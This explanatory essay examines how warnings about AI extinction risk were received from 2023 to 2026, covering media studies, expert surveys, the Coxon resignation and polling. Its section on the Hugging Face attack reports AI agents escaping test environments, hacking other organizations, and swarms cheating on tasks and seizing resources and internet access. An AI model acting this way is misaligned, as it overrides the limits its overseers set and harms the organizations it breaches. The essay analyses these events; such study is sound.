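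The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both documents at a White House briefing. When he asked about the letter, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, pointed to the administration's existing AI principles. He then quoted the line about everyone dying, attributed it to "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", and asked whether she agreed that this "does not sound good". The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records laughter at that point. Jean-Pierre laughed too and remarked on Doocy's delivery. "It sounds crazy," he said. "But is it?" She replied that there was a "comprehensive process in place" and later thanked him "for the drama", according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*.

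Some outlets covered the exchange as comedy. Mediaite's headline was *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room*, and *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023), in *The Independent*, also led with the laughter. Yudkowsky's reputation probably had little to do with the laughter, because Doocy had called him an expert without naming him. People were laughing at the claim and at Doocy's delivery, since he had phrased the question like a joke. More eminent backers might have helped, since the question about the letter got a straight answer a minute earlier, but that question was also much milder.

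On May 1, 2023, *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whom it called "the Godfather of A.I.", had left Google and was warning of the dangers of AI. Hinton said he had not left to criticize Google, which he thought had acted responsibly.

The extinction statement followed on May 30, under the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn" in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The nonprofit's director, Dan Hendrycks, kept it to 22 words because the signatories disagreed about the threat and the remedies. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), he told *The New York Times* that he hadn't wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". The organizers chose the word "extinction" because "existential risk" was more open to interpretation, according to an article excerpted by The Living Library.

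Few people could call Hinton or Bengio a crank, but critics raised other objections. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI, wrote in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one", and pointed to inaccurate and prejudiced systems already used in policing and hiring. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* suggested that the statement might be salesmanship. Altman and Hassabis, whose companies were building the technology, had both signed it, which made it harder to mock but easier to dismiss as marketing.

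### Did eminent names change the coverage?

Coverage became more alarmed, but it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the signatories. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares 5,846 articles from American, British and Indian outlets in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Language about warning became up to three times as common. Two people also read 400 sentences about danger and recorded what each presented as the threat. The table gives both of their results.

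| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI per month | 132 | 842 |
| Danger sentences in which AI was the threat | 35% and 31% | 64% and 67.5% |
| Danger sentences with a broad or unspecified threat from AI | 13% and 16% | 28% and 30.5% |

Much of the increase came from concrete problems such as fraud and cheating in school. Journalists also quoted experts and leaders more often. The second period ended around May 30, so it included the pause letter and Hinton's departure but almost none of the response to the extinction statement. The study's design cannot separate the effect of the letters from that of ChatGPT, which had given millions of people a reason to take AI seriously.

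Existential risks were a small part of news coverage of AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles about those harms, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Only 7.24% raised existential risks, while half raised social and economic ones, such as job losses and election misinformation, and a third raised legal ones, such as privacy and discrimination. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that most articles about AI in Sweden made no argument about risk, and that articles about long-term risk increased less than those about short-term risk.

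These counts contradict the Abundance Institute's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which claims that existential risk "gets most of the attention". But the counts don't measure prominence, and a few front-page stories about extinction could make more of an impression than hundreds of short items about privacy. Allaham and colleagues also had to leave out most paywalled articles, and their software often disagreed with human readers about an article's category.

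Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. Through 2024, at least, it had not become an issue mainly for one side of the press, as climate change had.

The scientists' comparison of AI with nuclear war caught on. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, and found that all three commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. But the newspapers also treated AI's advance as unavoidable, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. Magalhães thinks this served the big technology companies. It would also have hurt the case for a pause, because readers who accept that AI is dangerous may still see no point in a pause if they think nobody can stop AI.

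### "Doomer", "cult" and "TESCREAL"

As the warnings spread, so did the names for people who gave them. In April 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who argues that the media are fueling an "AI panic", wrote a mock definition of "AI doomer" for Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. She wrote that doomers make up scenarios without evidence, have seen too much science fiction, think only they can stop AI, and want money for it. Technology analyst Adam Thierer suggested adding that they ignore trade-offs. Weiss-Blatt decided that Yudkowsky met every criterion, but that Gary Marcus, a scientist who mainly feared misinformation, was not a doomer.

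Under her definition the scenarios are fake, so a doomer cannot be right. Others use the word more neutrally, and by 2025 reporters at *The Atlantic*, Axios and *MIT Technology Review* were using it in ordinary news writing, although many of the people it describes prefer to be called AI safety advocates.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a related charge in 2023, writing that AI doomism was becoming "indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion". Some critics mean something specific by such comparisons. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts the reasons people give in debates about AI risk, includes a speaker who compared the movement to a new religion, saying its members made something up when asked how AI would kill everyone. That criticism concerns the quality of the argument and can be checked, whereas calling people a cult without giving a reason only discourages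 others from listening to them.

Critics also pointed to links between AI warnings and effective altruism. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund had recently offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of the danger from AI. His fraud hurt the movement's reputation, though attention to AI risk still surged a few months later. After OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman in November 2023, the OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla blamed board members' "religion" of effective altruism. Weiss-Blatt said soon afterwards, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), that the movement's reputation was "deteriorating, and backlash is coming".

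Torres and Timnit Gebru popularized the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share members, an ambition to transform humanity with technology and intellectual roots in eugenics. The movements do share members, but the acronym groups people who want to build AGI as fast as possible with people who want to ban it, so it's a poor guide to how dangerous any one of them thinks AI is.

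In *Salon*, Torres's case against the doomers relies more on their behavior. Jaan Tallinn has called AGI "by far the biggest risk" of the century, yet he invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. Torres compares such people to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain. They usually reply that somebody would build AGI anyway, so careful people had better do it first. Listeners can reasonably hold this record against the doomers' proposals, but it is no reason to think AGI is safe, and Torres agrees that the race to build it is dangerous.

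The worst publicity came in 2025. That January, a US Border Patrol agent died in a shootout after a traffic stop in Vermont, and reporters connected the people in the car to a small group called the Zizians, which they linked to six deaths in all. Some members had once been part of Bay Area rationalist circles but had broken with that community years earlier, and in 2019 police arrested four of them at a protest outside a rationalist retreat. The reporting describes a conflict with a landlord and the traffic stop, among other events, but no attack meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. The actions of a few people who had fallen out with a community of thousands are weak evidence about its judgment and no evidence about the risks of AI.

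### Out of favor in Washington

For a while the warnings had influence. Barack Obama voiced worries about AI, and in October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on it. Within days, TheWrap published *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, which allowed that doomers might be sincere but argued that others with different intentions were exploiting them.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In October, Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* reported that doomers had "lost their foothold with U.S. policymakers". The article covered a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. More than 800 people had signed it, including Hinton,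 Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Warnings were coming from a wider range of people than ever and asked for more than the 2023 letter had, but the government was listening less.

The people giving warnings were also becoming more desperate. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), published in *The Atlantic*, quoted Nate Soares as saying "We've run out of time" to put enough safeguards in place, and Tegmark as saying people could lose control in two years. The movement was "more panicked—and harder to dismiss", according to the article's subtitle.

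Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. It became a bestseller and divided reviewers. David Shariatmadari reviewed it respectfully in *The Guardian*. Jacob Aron, in *New Scientist*, found its arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed. Adam Becker, in *The Atlantic*, called the doomers "useful idiots" whose talk of godlike machines helped the AI companies. Perhaps the most telling criticism came from people who shared the book's worry about AI. Clara Collier, who edits *Asterisk*, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism, thought the book had not properly defended its assumption that AI would improve itself very suddenly. She had no reason to find Yudkowsky and Soares strange, so her doubts are good evidence that the argument had gaps.

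Events in the industry also seemed to weaken the case of those warning about AI. After GPT-5 disappointed users in August 2025, David Sacks declared that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", and his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who work on AI safety for "The AI doomers feel undeterred", which *MIT Technology Review* published that December. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly. Russell said the case "isn't about imminence", and one researcher thanked God for the extra time. Hinton said the biggest change in recent years was that "people who are hard to dismiss", such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, now saw the danger. Mocking one missed deadline was therefore a weak reply to people whose argument did not depend on it, although some of them, like Tegmark, had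 encouraged the mockery by predicting short timelines.

Skeptical pieces continued into 2026, such as *Profound confusion vexes AI 'doomers'* in *China Daily* (Edesess, 2026). The US government had begun to act on AI by then, but not because doomers had persuaded it. On June 2, Trump signed an order that provides for a 30-day security review of the most powerful models before general release. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes the order as a response to national security concerns, with no sign that the administration thought AI inherently dangerous. Serious incidents followed in July.

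### Were the critics judging the argument?

Much of this criticism would have been the same whoever gave the warnings. Ng thought the danger was too distant, Sharkey wanted evidence, and Collier questioned an assumption. Expert critics kept objecting after Hinton's conversion, which suggests that reputation was not the main obstacle.

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and serves technology companies. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) sets out the second criticism, that such talk makes products seem powerful, attracts investment and helps executives influence regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that executives are not the only prominent voices, and that companies in many industries lobby for self-regulation without any talk of extinction. The news counts also give little sign that extinction is crowding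 out present harms, since articles about social harms outnumbered those about extinction by seven to one. Even if these criticisms were true, they would be reasons to talk about extinction less, not to think it won't happen.

The best evidence on what experts think comes from surveys, but critics object to those too. In late 2023 Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, sent a survey to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 replied. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because some questions told researchers to assume that AI would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven took part and regretted it because the survey did not say how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face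 noted that it left out conferences on AI ethics.

Those are fair criticisms of the method. A 14% response rate leaves plenty of room for bias, and many of the people who answered may never have thought hard about the question. Other critics objected to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruists. Grace replied that she could "denounce EA or something", and noted that she had written one of the best pieces arguing against the claim that AI will cause extinction. The funding is a reason to check the wording of the questions, which is public, and critics who did so found real problems, but it isn't an additional reason to reject the answers.

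In a smaller survey from 2025, Field found that experts fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed with each of three statements, and each group's average answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
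|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The academics were close to neutral on whether the risks were overstated, a much milder view than calling the idea a religion. Their written comments also mostly addressed substance. One respondent objected that researchers were naively extending a trend line, and another said the real danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

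But about 63% of respondents had never heard of *instrumental convergence*, or had heard only the name. It is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gain power, and it is central to the case for extinction risk. People who knew the concept were less likely to call the risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation). Among those familiar with *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

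Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and about a tenth of his sample worked on AI safety. Only about 10% of the people he emailed responded. Still, an expert who has never encountered the central argument can't have rejected it on its merits. Some presumably had other reading priorities. Others may have skipped it because of who was making it, in which case the messengers' image kept them from considering the argument.

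Field also tested whether reading about the risk changed minds. He randomly assigned respondents a passage by Russell, a passage by one of two less conventional authors, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary *Wired* article on AI. Respondents found Russell's passage the most plausible, but none of the passages shifted opinions by a statistically significant amount. The passages differed in content as well as author. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

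## Why did a warning from inside the companies spread in September 2026?

The warning about AI that spread furthest came in 2026 from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher little known outside the AI companies. In 2023, by contrast, the danger of AI seemed to reach front pages because of Geoffrey Hinton's eminence.

### One week in September

OpenAI's leaders already sounded worried. In the days before Coxon resigned, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, "An Alien Mind", warning that the world was unprepared for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help.

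Coxon worked on *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. On the evening of September 8, he announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic that day. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that AI developers sincerely thought it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt. He wrote that executives chose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, but that he heard the same people express fear in private. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), notes that Coxon also thought the solution might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

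Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes later, according to time stamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees tended to worry more, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Another colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

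The next day Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported a similar statement from Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had long expected AI to advance gradually enough for people to make it safe. On taking a new safety role there, he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

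Politicians reacted within about two days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders repeated his call for a pause, and Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Anthropic's first official response was a standard statement about its strong safeguards. On September 12, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that called for slower development. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees. A day later, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In January, by contrast, he had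 criticized "doomerism" for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, although he also wrote then that the world was much closer to real danger than in 2023.

On September 14, President Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". He wrote that the only control AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He blamed Democrats for the panic and listed it with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026). The same day, he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a live interview and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

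### Earlier warnings that reached fewer people

By September 13, Coxon's first post had 169 million views on X, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. One person can account for several views, so reports that the posts had reached more than 100 million people probably overstated the audience. The table compares the episode with four earlier warnings from the industry that Lichtenberg discusses. Of those four, he gives view counts only for Leike's and Mrinank Sharma's.

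| Warning | Speaker's seniority | Cost to the speaker | Wording | Support from colleagues | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | Turing Award winner, late in his career | Left Google | AI might surpass people much sooner than he had thought | Hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement four weeks later | ChatGPT was five months old, and data centers were not a political issue |
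| Leike, May 2024 (6.1 million views) | Co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence | Left OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, resigned the same month | The press was following a boardroom dispute at OpenAI |
| Sharma, February 2026 (about 1 million) | Researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team | Left Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | Little in public | Opinion was just turning against data centers |
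| Open letter, July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees, including Anthropic co-founders and Pachocki | Kept their jobs | Asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI | The signatories backed one another | OpenAI's models had recently escaped a test environment |
| Coxon, September 2026 (169 million) | Little-known researcher, aged 27 | Left Anthropic before his first shares vested | The companies were "gambling with our lives" | Hubinger, Marks, Benton and others, mostly within a day | More had come out about the escapes, and most people opposed new data centers nearby |

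Seniority didn't determine reach, since the least senior speaker had by far the largest audience. Two other comparisons are more informative because each holds a factor constant.

Hubinger gave much the same warning twice. Newton recalls that in a 2022 talk, Hubinger guessed that an AI that thinks it can kill us "just murders us". Few people outside the field noticed. His post in September 2026 drew about 40 million views. He had the same beliefs both times, so most of the difference in attention must come from something else, such as his position, the events of 2026 or the attention Coxon had already attracted.

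Pachocki was far more senior than Coxon, and his essay came out within days of Coxon's posts. It covered the same danger, for readers who had heard about the same incidents. The essay impressed specialists like Newton but caused no panic, so the public mood of September 2026 can't be the whole explanation either.

### A costly signal from an unlikely critic

Coxon had given something up to speak, which was one reason to listen to him. If that is why his warning spread, warnings from people who gave up the most, or who were least likely to speak out, should have spread furthest.

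Personal sacrifice doesn't separate the cases very well, because Hinton, Leike and Sharma all gave up jobs too. Leike soon moved to Anthropic, while Sharma left to study poetry, according to Newton. Coxon left about two months before his shares vested. They could have been worth a lot, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that might value it at $2 trillion.

These cases differ in how unlikely the critic was. Leike and Sharma were safety researchers, so people could expect them to worry, but Coxon's job was to make models more capable. Hubinger was also a safety researcher, but he publicly agreed that his employer's product might kill everyone, which companies don't normally let their managers say before a stock market listing.

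Coxon was a more likely critic than he first seemed. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long wanted to build human-level AI, reports in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in political technology. The next year he reportedly received a scholarship of about $20,000 from a foundation that funds effective altruism, although Goertzel calls the exact figure gossip. Few readers knew this in the first days, so Coxon's job could still explain why they found him persuasive. But his background makes his warning weaker evidence, because someone who feared AI before working on it was more likely to leave alarmed, whatever he saw inside.

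### The attack on Hugging Face

The summer's incidents gave people a reason for alarm that didn't depend on trusting anyone's forecast. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes to May, when AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI and got onto the internet. In July some of them hacked other companies, including Hugging Face. Large groups of agents, known as *swarms*, coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. OpenAI disclosed the problem at the end of July, and in late August an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, showed that it had been worse than the company first suggested.

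OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems, and both paused some evaluations, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic's models had compromised at least three organizations.

If incidents drove the reaction, warnings should have done much better after July than before, and people should name the incidents when they explain why they changed their minds. Some people did name them. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum titled a post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones for the first time*, and explained that the agents were trying to do things that would make their goals easier to reach. This is close to instrumental convergence, a concept most of the experts in Field's survey didn't know. Amodei cited the swarm in his essay and said he worried that a similar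 one could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. But forum writers and Amodei had thought about the danger for years, so their reactions are weak evidence about the ordinary people who read Coxon.

The July open letter is a problem for this explanation, because it followed the first news of an escape and had far more senior signatories, yet drew much less attention. A defender could reply that the worst details only came out in August. The signatories also made a technical request in careful language, while Coxon wrote that the companies were gambling with people's lives.

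The incidents were a good reason to take the warning more seriously, whether or not they helped it spread. Skeptics had asked for evidence that models would slip out of human control, and the incidents provided some. That evidence fell well short of showing that AI could cause extinction, since the companies regained control and nobody died.

### Anger over data centers and jobs

Many Americans disliked AI before they heard anything about extinction. Lichtenberg notes that three opinion trackers all showed the public turning against data centers in February and March 2026. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. Over the summer, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, moved to restrict an industry they had welcomed.

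On this account, Coxon's warning spread because he told people who already distrusted the companies that they were right to. Warnings should then spread further as opposition grows, which fits Hinton and Leike, who spoke before there was any. Sharma's resignation and the July letter fit less well, because the resignation came just as opinion was turning and the letter came after it had turned. Coxon's accusation against the companies should also have appealed to people more than his technical warning. His first post, accusing the companies of irresponsibility, got about seven times as many views as the one saying that AI could kill everyone, but the first post in a thread nearly always gets the most views.

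Anger might explain why people shared the posts, but not what they believed. Someone who lives near a data center can enjoy seeing a company embarrassed by its own employee and still think extinction is far-fetched.

### Luck and endorsement

How far a cascade spreads can depend on small accidents, as in Granovetter's model. Lichtenberg suggests that the timing of an algorithm, or which accounts shared a post first, can decide which of two nearly identical warnings spreads.

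If that is what happened, the post's spread should have surprised even experts, and it did. Newton, who writes about AI for a living, at first thought little of Coxon's post because he had seen others like it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, says nobody, including Coxon, knew the thread would go so viral. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the events of 2026 had dried out.

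Several commentators think the endorsements mattered most. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, notes that former employees had given similar warnings before and that the responses were the bigger shock. Axios judged that Hubinger's agreement made the warning "vastly more explosive". According to paddo, the company had met earlier resignations with silence. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, since Altman conceded in 2024 that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. But nobody of Hubinger's rank had backed a colleague's warning with an estimate that everyone might die.

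The attention could also have caused the endorsements. Employees may have replied because everyone they knew was reading the thread. One reply by Drake Thomas, a little-known Anthropic employee, got about as many views as Sharma's resignation, and what he wrote can hardly explain that many views.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a *preference cascade*, meaning that people revealed beliefs they had been hiding. That may be true of some of the employees who spoke up, but it doesn't fit Hubinger, who had said the same thing openly for years, or the more than 1,100 people who had signed a letter in July. Many of the members of the public who shared the posts had only just learned that AI researchers estimate the odds of extinction, so they weren't revealing an old belief either.

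### Why one episode can't settle it

We can't separate four explanations with five cases when incidents, anger and the apparent power of the models all increased together. The comparison also works backward from the warning that went viral, so anything distinctive about Coxon looks like a cause. A fair test would need an equally blunt resignation in April, before the escapes, and another in September that no colleague endorsed.

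Incidents and anger help explain why a warning could spread in the fall of 2026 but not in 2022. They don't explain why Coxon's warning spread and Pachocki's didn't. Coxon's bluntness, his resignation, Hubinger's reply and luck are more likely reasons. None of these explanations requires an unusually trustworthy messenger. Sharing Coxon's post to make fun of it also added to its view count as much as sharing it out of fear.

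### The case that the warnings serve the companies

Critics suspected the companies from the start, and their best argument allows that the warnings were sincere. In Ball's view, the technology industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men who build things beyond ordinary comprehension, so successfully that its own people now believe it. A product that might end the world must be extraordinarily powerful, so fear of it flatters its makers and excites their investors. Ball complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, because they assumed that the builders must know best. He thinks critics should therefore challenge the whole framing instead of arguing about whether the probability is 10%.

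Regulation could be the second benefit for the leading companies. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) sets out the argument that public worry leads to rules, which these companies help to write, and that the rules make it so expensive to experiment with new models that nobody can challenge the leaders.

Amodei's response to Coxon gives this argument some support. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In paddo's reading, Amodei agreed about the problem but kept control of the solution, because Anthropic would still set its own pace. A company can benefit from an employee's sincere warning even if it didn't plan the warning.

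Others saw an organized campaign. The researcher Parker Thayer pointed out that accounts belonging to "doomers" had amplified Coxon's thread in its first minutes, when amplification most influences the algorithm. He traced their funding to foundations backed by two of Anthropic's investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. He found it suspicious that a whistleblower had appeared so close to the release of Sanders's bill, and described the thread as the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Elon Musk replied that the groundwork for "this psy op" had been laid long before. In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), Émile Torres, who is no ally of Musk's, also saw what "appears to be a coordinated effort".

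There was some coordination. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Later that month Pirate Wires, a technology publication, cited unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with outside groups. The Free Republic forum post *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) reproduces the claim. If the claim is true, it is a fair reason to trust Coxon less, because it bears on his honesty.

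Lambert's version of the distraction charge doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He thinks AI could well cause disasters, such as cyberattacks on power grids or biological attacks, and regrets that the most extreme fear was the one that reached the public.

### What the critics have to explain

The charges don't fit together very well. If the aim was to regulate AI into oblivion, Anthropic would be one of the first companies to suffer, so the campaign can't easily also be a plan to enrich it. Trump noticed this. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and took it as a reason to doubt their business sense. The experiments in which a criminal argued for tougher courts suggest it is a reason to believe them, if the rules they want would really hurt them. Musk's position is also awkward, because he owns a rival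 AI company, has put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20%, and was among the executives asking for more oversight.

The marketing theory also doesn't fit the dates well. Hubinger was already giving his warning in 2022, when Anthropic had no chatbot to sell. Investors didn't seem to like the warning, and stocks slipped on September 14 at the prospect of a slower AI buildout. A fall in chip suppliers' share prices isn't the same as harm to Anthropic, but a successful advertisement for AI should not have made investors expect a slower buildout.

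The people who spoke out faced different consequences. Coxon gave up his job and his shares, and Lambert says that many people then attacked him over personal matters and details of his account on X. But he also became famous and told *Time* that he hoped to do public work on where AI is heading, so resigning may have helped his next career. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, though many people called Hubinger's post a communications disaster. Thomas wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo's writers asked whether he and his colleagues would really do so when Anthropic's listing brought in billions. The question is reasonable, since Thomas had only promised to give up his equity, while Coxon had already given up his shares.

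Coordination is weak evidence of bad faith because, as both paddo and Lambert point out, people who leave a company with something to say often brief a newspaper and ask friends to share the news. Coordination does mean that the early sharers shouldn't be treated as independent judges, or the size of the audience as a measure of the danger. But the campaign theory does little to explain why Hubinger, Marks and Benton agreed with Coxon, since they still worked for the company he had accused and had more to lose than to gain by agreeing.

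Axios' reporters had spoken with dozens of insiders over several months and found them increasingly frightened, which is good evidence that the fear is sincere, though sincere people can still be wrong. Lambert defends Coxon's good faith but thinks that employees at the leading labs, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He doubts that self-improvement will lead to runaway progress, because he expects human bottlenecks and the models' weaknesses to slow it down. That is a better objection than the charge that the warnings are marketing, because it would hold even if no one at Anthropic had a financial motive.

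Trump and Huang both had reasons to call the danger a hoax whether or not it was one, because Trump had tied his presidency to the AI boom and Huang sells the chips it runs on. Trump's posts came six days after Coxon's, too late to affect how the warning spread but early enough to influence how Republicans saw it. The party had no clear line yet, because Cruz had called the warning frightening and Hawley had begun to investigate.

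## What do polls show about trust in the messengers and belief in the risk?

Three weeks after Jacob Coxon's posts, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who include some of the best-known people warning about this risk.

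At least 47% of adults must hold both views (73 + 74 − 100 = 47), and the overlap would be about 54% if concern and distrust were unrelated. So roughly half the country worries about the danger without trusting the executives who talk about it. This is some evidence against the idea that people accept a frightening claim only from someone they trust, though how strong it is depends on what the 73% actually believe and who else they have been listening to.

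### Why the headline numbers differ

Other polls have put belief in the danger much lower. The online magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters and found that 27% thought extinction from AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) takes its figure from a poll by Politico and the research firm Public First. The polling firm YouGov (2025) asked people to choose the most likely causes of human extinction, and only 16% included AI. Differences in the questions explain much of the variation in these results.

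| Poll | Date | What the question asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | August 2025 | The most likely causes of human extinction, up to three | 16% chose AI, 55% nuclear war, 34% climate change |
| The Argument, in Jain | May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, in Common Dreams | September 2026 | How big the chance is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
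| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | How concerned people are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

One person could give very different answers to these questions without changing her mind. If she shared Evan Hubinger's view that the chance of AI killing everyone is a little over 10%, she would tell The Argument that extinction is not likely, might tell Politico that the chance is moderate, and would almost certainly tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned.

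"Concerned" is especially ambiguous because it can describe how likely people think a disaster is or how bad they think it would be. The Quinnipiac question also doesn't specify how AI would threaten survival. When the pollsters asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans do worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

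At the other extreme, 17% of Americans in the Politico poll were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Some of them probably only meant that they were almost certain it was possible, since otherwise about one American in six would be as pessimistic as Eliezer Yudkowsky.

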